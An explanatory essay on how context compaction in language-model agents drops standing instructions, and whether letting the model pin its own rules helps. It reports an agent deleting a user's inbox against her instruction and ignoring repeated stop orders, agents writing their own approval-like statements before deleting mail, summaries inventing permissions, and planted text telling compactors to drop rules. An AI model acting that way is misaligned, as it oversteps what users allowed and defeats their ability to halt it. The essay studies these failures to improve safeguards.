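# Letting a language model decide which of its own instructions are protected from pruning

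## How agents lose instructions and what pinning is meant to do

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, such as reading files, sending messages and running commands. At each step the model can read only a limited amount of text. An agent that runs for hours produces far more than that, so the software around the model keeps shortening the older text, and this sometimes removes an instruction that a user meant to stay in force. Pinning is meant to prevent this. Someone marks the instruction, and the software then keeps it word for word, whatever else it removes. A designer can let the model itself decide which instructions matter enough to mark, but this may move the problem rather than solve it.

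### One session, from instruction to action

A model's context is the text available to it when it chooses its next step. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every model has a maximum. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, runs the model's tool calls (such as a search, a file read or an email) and appends each result. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking agents' summaries, describes the context as the agent's working state, with observations, constraints and unfinished goals all in the same text.

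*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) follows an imagined office assistant through such a session. The assistant has one standing instruction, which stays in force across later steps: never email anyone outside the company's domain. The rule arrived in the conversation, perhaps in a policy document the assistant loaded. Early on, a user asks the assistant to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer, and the assistant refuses and routes the message internally. Files, query results and a long email thread then accumulate in the context after the rule, until the context exceeds a length limit and the harness has to prune it, that is, remove text.

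The crudest pruning deletes the oldest turns. Agent products mostly use compaction, in which a compactor, usually the same model that is doing the task, writes a short summary and the harness replaces the older history with it. Chu (2026) points out in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* that the agent writes this summary for itself and later reads it as its own notes. Often no person looks at it in between. In Chen's example, the summary records how far the contract work has got but leaves out the email rule. When a user again asks for the draft to go to the lawyer, the same model sends it, because the rule is no longer in the text it reads.

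Compaction discards nearly all of the history it summarizes. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several compactors histories of 100,000 tokens and got back summaries that were on average 182 times shorter. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were about the same length, a few hundred tokens.

To pin a piece of text, the harness keeps it outside the history and puts it back unaltered after every compaction. A pinned rule took up only about 47 tokens in Chen's tests. Some harnesses already do this for part of the context without calling it pinning. Several preserve the system message, the opening text that an agent's operator writes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also reloads the instruction file in a project's main folder from disk after each compaction, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Instruction files in subfolders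 are summarized with everything else and return only when the agent next touches a matching file. How well the harness protects a rule therefore depends on where the rule is written, and rules that a user types into the chat are poorly protected.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent such a rule in chat in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and command through messaging apps, to sort her email. After it had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, she pointed it at her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages. Willison (2026), who reproduced her posts on his blog, describes screenshots in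 which, within four minutes, she asked from her phone what was going on, told the agent not to do that, and twice told it to stop, the second time in capitals, while it kept running deletion commands. She ended the session by running to the computer and killing the processes.

The usual explanation comes from Yue herself, who wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This is plausible, and the experiments below show that compaction can lose an instruction this way, but it is still one user's reconstruction. None of the press reports reproduces the summary that the agent worked from, and Yue acknowledged that there might be a second cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to a reader who suspected that other instructions had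 told the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted all the instructions of that sort that she could find, but had perhaps missed something. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. She gave those orders after the compaction, so compaction cannot have removed them before the agent's next commands.

Wang and colleagues turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 messages and tools to list, read and delete them. The opening request was to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The deletion tool had no approval step, so only that instruction protected the mail. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then said "Keep going" or something similar, but never authorized a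 deletion.

The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted mail in 30 sessions afterward. In a third condition, the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions.

Wang and colleagues produced 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each from its summary with five different phrases, so the 100 sessions rest on only 20 summaries. The 25 sessions in which the instruction survived came from just five of them. Still, deletions were clearly more common when the summary had lost the instruction. They occurred in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions whose summary had kept it (8%).

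The 13 sessions in the third condition are relevant to pinning because a pin does roughly the same thing as restating a lost rule. Restating the rule helped considerably but did not restore the earlier record. Besides omitting the rule, the summaries had evidently introduced other problems. In the session that the paper illustrates, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email, which conflicts with the restated rule. In one failed session, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

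Chu measured how often summaries add permissions or restrictions that the record does not support. Two AI readers confirmed false authorizations in 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries by two small open-weight models, and invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. When Chu replaced the false authorizations with neutral filler and reran the agent, the number of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, though Chu had not planned that pooled comparison in advance. Pinning a true rule keeps it in the context but has no effect on a false permission next to it.

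### Is the summary to blame?

Chen's experiments cover nine tasks and seven models, each from a different developer. Each session begins with a rule, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that the model would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. Five of the rules are arbitrary organizational policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. The other four are safety norms that models tend to follow without being told, such as not deleting a production database. Chen ran every task three times for each model under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. A program, rather than a model, identified violations by checking the final tool call for the forbidden effect.

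No model broke the rule when it was in full view, but after a single compaction, models broke it in 30% of episodes. That is about two thirds of the 47% rate for models that had never received the rule. The rate after compaction varied widely by model, from zero for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose most for arbitrary policies, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for safety norms. A model whose training already inclines it against leaking a password doesn't need that rule in its context, but it can't know about a spending limit from training.

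For five of the seven models, Chen then used a separate model to check whether each summary still contained the rule. The models violated the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. In some episodes, Chen had planted text to crowd the rule out or to tell the compactor to omit it, so the share of lost rules is higher than ordinary compaction would give.

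By itself the comparison leaves open whether the careless summarizers are also careless agents. Two further tests address this. In one, Chen edited the summaries by hand for GLM-5.1, the model with the clean record. A summary without the rule gave 60% violations, and the same summary with the rule put back gave none. In the other, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pairing on the five arbitrary policies:

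| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came from its summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs on its own summaries, but in only 13% on GLM's. Chen concludes that the compactor drives the failure and the agent does not. This understates the agent's role a little, since violation rates on the same DeepSeek summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted on them. Still, all three acting models did well on summaries that tended to keep the rule, and none did well on summaries that tended to lose it.

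A rival explanation is that long contexts weaken rules even when nobody removes them. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports that agents become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation gets longer but continue to follow positive requirements, and attributes this to competition for the model's attention. Chen checked for the effect with GLM and found no violations in an uncompacted history, but that history was short, at 5,900 tokens. The inbox experiment is better evidence because the agent followed its instruction up to 100,000 tokens and broke it only after compaction had made the context much shorter. Both effects may well exist, but context length cannot explain these results.

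Where a rule enters the context also makes a large difference. Chen gave three models the same five policies through different channels and then compacted the context. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy came from a user's instruction, by 45 when it came from a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. They did not rise when the policy was in the system message, largely because the harness excluded that message from compaction. This was, in effect, a first demonstration of pinning, and when Chen explicitly pinned rules in the other channels, violations in the main experiment returned to zero. However, users seldom write the system message, and nobody can add a rule to it in advance if they only think of the rule halfway through the work.

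### Why a summary drops a rule that nothing has called on

Compactors follow their prompts. The default prompt for Claude models in *Compaction*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, gives the summary's purpose as "to provide continuity so you can continue to make progress towards solving the task". The default prompt in Inspect, the testing framework of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), specifies five items: the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. A rule against emailing outsiders doesn't fit the first four, and it fits the fifth only if the compactor predicts that someone will ask for such an email.

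Explicitly asking for rules does not solve this problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asked for constraints that should persist, but their compactors still dropped many. They hypothesize that a model writing a summary selects what is needed to continue, and that the constraints are needed only to continue correctly. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt aimed at constraints, which improved retention, but it stayed below 40% on long chat histories.

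Prohibitions are also harder to retain because obeying them leaves no trace. An agent that must build a login page produces files, test results and remarks about the page, any of which can help the compactor preserve the requirement. An agent that must not touch the billing code produces nothing about billing as long as it complies. Wang and colleagues found some indirect support for this when they tested a method that keeps only the last five turns of a session. The method retained at most 0.4% of rules that the researchers had inserted once at the start of the history, but 17.5% of rules that occurred naturally in coding sessions. The researchers noticed that in some of those coding sessions the agent had repeated the rule while working.

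Standing instructions also tend to come early, and compactors are more likely to keep what comes late. One of the better compactors that Wang and colleagues tested kept the rule 36% of the time when it was at the start of a 100,000-token history of tool use, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Retention was higher in shorter histories, reaching nearly 90% at 10,000 tokens of the same kind of material. Labelling a rule as important helped somewhat. Across the compactors and settings in the study, an average of 17% of the inserted rules survived.

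Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarization prompt when the default one drops something that a later turn needs. That works when the developer knows what later turns will need, but if a rule from the first message has not yet applied, nobody has had occasion to find out that a later turn will need it.

### Capable agents, lost rules and few violations

Most of the evidence so far comes from open-weight or smaller models and from situations that researchers built to expose the failure. Salle and colleagues instead tested strong agents on long, realistic tasks, such as replicating machine-learning papers and rebuilding a command-line program from its documentation and an executable copy. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the same harness and forced compaction at different lengths between 160,000 and 380,000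 tokens. Gemini rarely filled its context, so its runs provide little evidence about compaction.

Compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the replication task fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold. Salle and colleagues attribute the first two models' stable scores to the benchmarks, which they call compaction-friendly. The goal is fixed and the agent's progress is saved on disk, so an agent that has lost its history can read its own files and continue.

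The program-rebuilding task has three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not access the internet, and must write the implementation itself. These rules appear only once, in the first message, and were not on disk. On average, the first summary had lost about one of the three rules, and the tenth had lost about two. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76, and Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the rules are still in the context.

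Instructions survived more often in real sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 recorded sessions with a coding agent, and found 81% of them in the next summary, compared with 17% for Wang and colleagues. Several differences could explain the gap. The models differed, and Wang and colleagues inserted a single unconnected rule into a stitched-together history. Also, the largest group of the 269 constraints described what to build, and those disappeared only 6% of the time. Instructions on how to work disappeared 36% of the time and limits on what to touch 37%, and Yue's instruction was of this more vulnerable kind.

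The evidence does not show that agents broke rules more often after their summaries had dropped them. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the cases in which a summary had dropped it and 0.3% of the cases in which a summary had kept it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.33). In the users' sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones, which is also inconclusive. In ten of the twelve runs in which Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction, while the rule was still in plain sight, so pinning would not have prevented those violations.

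These results are more compatible with Chen's than they first appear. Chen's episodes always end with a request for something the rule forbids, so the 38% applies only to agents that have lost the rule and then face the situation it was meant for. That situation may never arise in ordinary coding work, since half of the constraints dropped in the users' sessions never became relevant again. The program-rebuilding runs also had only 26 violations after compaction, too few to distinguish a doubled risk from no added risk. The study does establish that losing a rule often does no harm, which also makes the loss hard to notice. The danger is greatest when the lost rule was the only thing preventing an action that the task would naturally lead to, such as deleting email when an agent is clearing out a mailbox and has a working deletion tool.

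Better models may reduce the problem. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries. The gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 is consistent with this, but the researchers cannot separate the effect from other differences in training. Even Opus 4.6 omitted at least one of three short rules from 43% of its summaries, so a user who has given an instruction like Yue's would want a more reliable way to preserve it.

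A pin is firmer, at least against deletion. It also has to be selective, because a harness that pinned everything would have nothing left to compact. Someone must therefore pick out, from thousands of sentences, the few that must bind the agent later. The harness's developer can do this for rules known in advance, and users can move a rule into a protected file if they think of it. A second model can look for rules in the user's messages, as an extractor built by Wang and colleagues does. The acting model can also choose, as it did in Yue's case, though only after it had lost her rule and the mail was gone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent then wrote her demand for approval into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents effectively survive compaction.

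## The regress argument, step by step

Suppose Yue's agent had been able to pin instructions from the start. To save her inbox, it would have had to recognize, when it first read "don't action until I tell you to", that those words would still matter a hundred thousand tokens later. But a model that reliably recognized this would presumably have put the instruction in its summary too, making the pin unnecessary. Many people who build agents have probably had this worry, but the literature on compaction doesn't seem to contain a full statement of it, so the version below is a reconstruction.

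Parts of this argument have been published. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) come closest in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*. In their system, a classifier labels every line of an agent's stored instructions and notes, and ordinary code then keeps each line labelled as a constraint word for word. They concede that a constraint can disappear when the classifier misses it, "so the guarantee rests entirely on τ's recall", where τ is the classifier and recall is the share of true constraints that it finds. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' memories from attack, makes the general point that defenses working through a model's judgment "are as strong as the model that applies them". *Heaviside Continuity of Rolling Coefficients for Eliminating Epistemic Entropy* (2026) warns that model-written summaries bring back a "self-judging pathology", but it is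 about a model that leaves its own failures out of the record, which is a different problem from forgetting a rule.

Assembled from these pieces, the argument runs:

1. A model that shortens its own context often misjudges which text will matter later, and so drops standing instructions.
2. Designers add pinning because of these misjudgments.
3. To decide what to pin is to judge which text will matter later.
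4. So a model that makes the pin decision will miss the instructions it would have dropped, and its pins will protect only instructions that were already safe.

The compaction experiments support premise 1, as does a direct measurement by Zerhoudi and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress 20 real agent configurations to half their length and told it to keep every safety rule verbatim, but only 53% of the rules survived. Some of that loss may come from the test, which cut off any output over the limit before scoring it.

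Some models, though, are good at choosing which evidence to keep. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for choosing when to compact and which parts of the history to summarize. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of a set of questions about American federal finances, compared with 21% when the harness triggered compaction automatically. Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool in only 4% of tasks and did worse than the automatic method at small limits. The study did not measure whether standing instructions survived. There is reason to expect models to be worse at keeping instructions than evidence, because nothing prompts a model to look for a prohibition it has lost. A model that has summarized away a figure can notice that it needs the figure and fetch the original from the archive, and GPT-6.1 Sol reopened archived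 material after 19% of its compactions.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives some support for premise 3. It models compaction as a game between an algorithm and an adversary that represents the agent's future information needs. The algorithm must commit to what it keeps before those needs are known. Keeping or dropping an instruction is therefore a forecast of whether the agent will need it, and pinning the instruction is a forecast over a longer period. One could answer that the language model doesn't need to forecast, because it could check only whether a sentence is a standing instruction, which is often clear from the wording. How much this helps in practice would have to be measured.

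The weakest step is the one from 3 to 4. Even if the pin decision and the compactor's decision are the same kind of judgment, they won't necessarily go wrong on the same instructions. Two proofreaders can miss different errors on the same page, and one proofreader who reads it twice can miss different errors each time.

### More judges, or more instructions

This is a regress because each of the two obvious repairs is open to the same objection again, though the two fail for different reasons.

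A designer who worries that the model will pin the wrong text might add a pass in which the model reviews its pins, then another to review that review, which starts a regress of judges. If every pass relies on the same judgment, a rule mistaken for background in the first pass will be mistaken for background in every later one. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example "Patient is allergic to penicillin," which is worded as a fact but prohibits a medical agent from prescribing amoxicillin. In their medical test, Sonnet's losses were concentrated among safety rules worded as statements. Classifiers that read each line once also found far fewer of these rules than of rules containing words like "never".

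Even a mechanical check can miss a rule that the classifier overlooked. After each compaction in their system, a program checks for every known constraint and restores any that are missing, which it did 27 times in the compaction tests. But the program gets its list of constraints from the classifier, so it can't look for any others. *Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models* (2025) shows how much can depend on such a selection step. Its method scores messages for importance and keeps the most important in full. With the scoring switched off, it passed none of 30 test runs.

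The results in *SAFE-Mem* suggest that the quality of the judge matters, which partly supports the regress argument and partly weakens it. When the system showed doubtful memories to the acting model with a warning label, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against GPT-5.6-terra and 19.6% against the weaker GPT-4o-mini. When the system withheld those memories, the rates fell to 2.6% and 6.2%. Withholding made the outcome depend less on the acting model, but a model still had to decide what to store and how to label it, and its decisions about what to retain matched human labels for 84% of the sentences written by the agent's principals. These results are about attacks, so they apply to forgotten rules only by analogy, but they suggest that a second judge can be worth adding if it is better than the first.

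The other repair leads to a regress of instructions. Suppose a user of an agent without a pinning feature writes "whenever you summarize, copy these three rules word for word". That sentence is also a standing instruction in the same context, so the compactor can drop it. If the user adds another sentence telling the model to keep the first one, the compactor can drop that too.

Devoto and colleagues incidentally showed how strongly a model's handling of its context can depend on one such line. They normally told the models to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at about 84% with that line and at 29% without it. Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the line, but started at 16% without it. The researchers removed the line on purpose, but a compactor that dropped it would probably have much the same effect.

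Ordinary code ends this regress. In the design by Wang and colleagues, for example, the harness itself appends the constraints to the summary, so no model has to copy them. If the acting model chooses what to pin, its context must also contain instructions saying that it can pin text and when it should, and those instructions could be lost too. But a harness can resend them at every step, in the system message or the pinning tool's description, so the designer needs to solve this problem only once.

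### Whether the regress is infinite

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. It describes two ways such a series can count against a theory. In some cases, the regress reveals a defect that would be a reason to reject the theory anyway. In others, the endlessness is itself the problem, typically because each member gets some property only from the next. The encyclopedia illustrates the second case with a woman who borrows a bag of sugar from a neighbour, who borrowed it from another neighbour, and so on without end. Everyone can say who lent them the sugar, but it is a mystery where the sugar came from.

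A rule stays in the context only if the instruction to keep it stays, and that instruction stays only if another one protects it. If the compactor can remove any of them, no instruction can guarantee that another will stay. A common philosophical response to such a regress is foundationalism, which looks for something that is secure without depending on anything else for its security. Here the foundation is the harness's code, because pruning the context doesn't change it.

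A judge's reliability does not come from another judge's approval. A pin step that finds 95% of standing instructions protects 95% of them, whether or not another judge has approved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar reply in the theory of knowledge. Peter Klein argues that one belief can be a reason for another simply by making it more probable, even though the first belief needs a reason of its own. Someone who wants to know that the pin step finds 95% does need outside evidence, such as a set of instructions labelled by hand, but measuring the step against that evidence is a finite task.

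So the regress of judges can do damage without being infinite, and in any real agent it is finite. If the pin step repeats the compactor's mistakes, the design has already failed at its first step, and further reviews only make the failure easier to see. If the pin step makes different mistakes, it has already helped. The regress is therefore one of those that reveal a separate defect, in this case shared error. It also fits what *Infinite Regress Arguments* (*Acta Analytica*, 2013) calls the Failure Theory, a use of these arguments that can show that a proposed solution never solves its problem. Pinning by the model would fail completely in this sense only if its errors coincided completely with the compactor's.

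### What shared errors cost

If the harness reliably keeps whatever the model pins, an instruction disappears only when the pin step misses it and the compactor then drops it. The expected share of instructions lost is therefore

loss = m × d

where m is the chance that the pin step misses an instruction, and d is the chance that the compactor drops an instruction that the pin step missed. The second number may be very different from the compactor's overall error rate, because the instructions that the pin step misses may be unusually hard ones.

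Suppose an agent has 100 standing instructions and goes through one compaction, and that the pin step and the compactor each have an error rate of 30%. Without pins, the agent loses 30 instructions. With pins, the pin step still leaves 30 instructions unprotected. If the compactor's errors are independent of the pin step's, it drops 30% of those, or 9 instructions. If the errors coincide, it drops all 30, the same number as without pins. In between, the expected loss is 9 + 21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of error, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a loss of 19.5.

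The same arithmetic shows what extra judges are worth. Suppose the harness pins an instruction if any of several passes selects it, and each pass misses 30%:

| Pin passes | Lost if all errors are independent | Lost if all errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| One | 9 | 30 |
| Two | 2.7 | 30 |
| Three | 0.8 | 30 |

Three mediocre judges would nearly solve the problem if their errors were independent, though they would also pin some instructions unnecessarily. Three copies of the same judge would not help, because they would all have the same blind spots. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the errors are shared.

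That evidence is mixed so far. The results on rules worded as statements suggest that errors are shared, even across different models, since Sonnet wrote the summaries and smaller OpenAI models did much of the classifying. But *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) suggests that the method of asking can greatly change the errors. When language models judged from the text which steps in a chain of reasoning could be removed, they were right at most 60% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, reached 80% or more. That study tested reasoning steps rather than instructions, but it shows that a model's activations can contain information about importance that a judge reading the same text misses.

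In long sessions, compaction happens repeatedly, but a pin decision may happen only once. If the compactor drops 30% of the remaining instructions each time, an agent without pins has lost 83 of its 100 instructions after five compactions. With one independent pin step at the start, it has lost 25. That is much worse than the 9 lost after a single compaction, because any of the five compactions can drop an instruction that the pin step missed. As compactions accumulate, d approaches 1 and the loss approaches m.

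Pinning also has an advantage under repeated compaction that the regress argument does not account for. Suppose the worst case, in which the pin step misses exactly the 30 instructions that the compactor drops the first time. The other 70 are now pinned and stay for the rest of the session. Without pins, the compactor would later have dropped most of those too. Pinning therefore reduces the total loss from 83 instructions to 30 without any improvement in the model's judgment, because the harness preserves the correct judgments the model made early on.

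This benefit depends on the compactor making new mistakes in later rounds, which it seems to do. In the test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of safety rules that survived fell from 53% after one round to 10% after five, though each round halved the text, leaving little room for anything by the end. Chen found that violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Step 4 of the argument is therefore too strong for long sessions. A model that pins with the same judgment it uses for summaries will still miss some instructions, but it can protect others that later rounds might have dropped.

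### Does the argument prove too much?

A model needs judgment to apply a pinned rule, just as it does to choose one. If a rule forbids emailing outsiders and a user asks the agent to forward a draft to a lawyer, the model has to work out that the lawyer is outside the company and that forwarding counts as emailing. If the model's judgment is too poor to choose the pins, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to obey them. The argument would then count against every instruction given to a model, so it is presumably wrong somewhere.

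The reply is that the argument depends on a measured weakness at one task, and models do much better at the other. None of Chen's models broke a rule that was in full view, and they didn't achieve this by refusing everything. When Chen gave three of the models allowed requests that resembled the forbidden ones, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit, they completed 99% of them with the rule pinned.

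Wang and colleagues measured both abilities in the same study. Their compactors lost most of the rules, but when the researchers placed the rule just before a question with two possible answers, the model chose the answer that obeyed it 94% to 98% of the time. With only the compacted context, it did so about 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The two-answer format and the rule's position made obeying easy, but the researchers saw the same pattern when models wrote free responses and used tools.

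The difference makes sense because a model obeying a rule can see both the rule and the request, and only has to compare them. To select the rule in advance, the model must find one sentence among thousands before anyone has made the request that makes that sentence important.

Still, models obey visible rules only fairly reliably. The agent in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted mail even after the researchers had restated the rule. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that compliance with prohibitions, such as never using a comma, stayed at or near 100%, but compliance with instructions to do something at the end of a response, such as closing with a set phrase, fell by as much as 50% in some models. The paper's explanation is that a ban on commas applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase comes only after hundreds of other words. The paper used only six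 test items of each type, and Gamage found the reverse over long conversations, with prohibitions fading first, so it would be a mistake to treat prohibitions as generally safe. But a user who pins "send me a report when you finish" should allow for the model failing to send the report even with the instruction still in its context.

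## Whether choosing what to pin is the same judgment as choosing what to drop

According to premise 3 of the regress argument, a model choosing what to pin judges which text will matter later, just as a compactor does. Even if that is right, a designer can vary at least four of the conditions under which a model makes this judgment.

The two decisions can be made at different times. A compactor decides what to drop when the context is full and most of it has to go, whereas a harness can request a pin decision as soon as a message arrives, while there is still plenty of room. The compactor also reads the whole history, while a pin step may read a single message. In compaction, the model is mostly asked what the agent needs to continue its task, but in a pin step it can be asked whether a sentence is a standing instruction. The pin decision can also be made by a different model.

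If a harness waits until the context is nearly full and then asks the acting model to pin anything important, it changes almost none of these conditions, and the regress argument applies almost fully. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a design at the other extreme. Before the main model answers a message, hand-written rules and a small classifier with 0.6 billion parameters decide whether the message sets a lasting constraint. For example, "Keep all future answers under 200 words" sets one, but "Summarize this article in 200 words" does not.

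### An extractor that reads only the user's messages

Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of decision on the same rules. They wrote 15 rules, such as never including the user's name in a reply or always searching the web before answering. They inserted each rule at the start of 50 long histories from each of three sources: ordinary chats, sessions of tool use, and research runs in which an agent works alone after one request. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. A human checked 50 of the summaries and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them.

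The average retention of 17% pools very different methods. Two of them kept almost none of the rules, and neither has a language model write a summary. One keeps the last five turns, and the other, LLMLingua-2, deletes words that a small classifier scores as dispensable. For the rest, the paper's figures average 9% for the open-weight models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on histories of 220,000 tokens. With one of its two prompts, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in the research runs but only 7% in the chats. That prompt had a section for the user's constraints, and the research histories contained only about two user messages, while the chats contained hundreds. A compactor can evidently be very good at keeping rules when its prompt asks for them and there are few user messages to search.

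The extractor always works under these easier conditions. It is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and it runs after every user message. It reads that message, the agent's previous reply (to make sense of phrases like "do that going forward") and the list of rules it has already found. Following its prompt, it adds an instruction to the list if the instruction would clearly still apply when the user asks about something unrelated several turns later. The harness attaches this list to every later summary.

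The list contained the inserted rule in 90% of the chat tests, 94% of the tool-use tests and 95% of the research tests. The six compactors that worked on the same histories averaged 1%, 12% and 5%. With the list attached, a model choosing between two answers obeyed the rule 93% to 96% of the time.

This suggests that choosing pins is a different and much easier judgment, but it isn't proof, because none of the models did both jobs. The compactors ran on gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-5.4-mini, so the comparison changes the model as well as the timing, the amount of text and the question. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since gpt-oss-120b is about thirteen times as large as the extractor. But the extractor runs on Qwen3.5, which is a newer generation than Qwen3 and may be better at spotting rules.

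Other experiments keep the model the same and change one condition at a time. In one, Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the compaction prompt telling the compactor to state every user constraint that should govern later responses. On the chats, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3. These are large improvements, but they close well under half of the gap to the extractor's 90%.

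The length of the history matters too, apparently because rules are harder to find in a long one. When the researchers halved the tool-use histories to 50,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b's retention rose by 23 percentage points for rules at the start and 13 for rules in the middle, but only 1 for rules at the end. The gains went to the rules that had moved closer to the compaction instruction, which comes after the history. If rules were being dropped because other content took up space in the summary, a shorter history should have helped the ones at the end as well.

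The same weakness appears when the model isn't asked for a summary. With the full history in its context and the rule at the start, gpt-oss-120b chose the answer that obeyed the rule in 59% to 71% of tests, depending on the source. Without any rule in the history, it chose that answer in 46% to 51%. The model mostly failed to connect the distant rule with the current question. It presumably hadn't judged the rule unimportant, since it had nothing to discard.

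Chen provides the best evidence on the effect of space, having varied the permitted length of the summary. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. A pin step that runs when a message arrives has no such limit, at least until the pins themselves take up a lot of room.

All of this counts against treating the two decisions as one, but the extractor's 90% to 95% probably overstates how well it would do with ordinary messages. In the standard version of the test, every rule began with "For the rest of this session", which made the rules much easier for the extractor to identify. The compactors read the same words, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests attached to software projects. One told the developer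 to "just ignore the runtime errors about being unable to send the tracing information". The best compactor kept 29% of these constraints, but Wang and colleagues report the extractor's results only for the inserted rules.

It is also unclear whether the extractor would have saved Yue's inbox. It is prompted to leave out instructions for the current task and to discard doubtful cases. Yue's instruction applied to one task and would have lapsed once she approved the deletions, so a strict reading of the prompt would exclude it. The test included a similar but more general rule, that the agent should show what it was about to do and wait for approval. The extractor did worst on rules of this kind, about which actions the agent may take, at 88% overall and 83% in the chats.

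The compactors and the extractor had some of the same weaknesses. Of the five categories of rule, the compactors did worst on rules about how to work, sometimes did equally badly on rules about permitted actions, and usually did best on preferences, such as metric over imperial units. The extractor also did best on preferences, and its two lowest scores were for the same two categories as the compactors'. Five categories are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if the errors were partly shared.

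### The same models in both jobs

Zerhoudi and colleagues gave Sonnet and three other models both jobs, in separate tests. One was the compression test, in which Sonnet kept 53% of the safety rules. In the other, the models labelled 200 single lines from agent configurations by type, and one of the types was "constraint".

| Model | Rules kept when compressing to half length | Rules recognized when labelling single lines |
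|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 73% |

Every model did better at labelling than at compression, by 28 to 41 percentage points. Opus's 73% is partly an artefact of its reasoning overflowing the one-word answer format. The compression prompt also mentioned safety rules explicitly, so the two questions were fairly similar. They differed mainly in the amount of text and the need to rewrite it within a limit.

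The comparison is rough because the two tests used different samples and the compression test cut off overlong output. The reference labels also came from GPT-5.4-mini, so its 87% measures how often it agreed with itself. When it labelled the lines a second time, it missed 13% of those it had previously called constraints. This suggests that some of its errors are closer to random than systematic, so a second pass could catch them.

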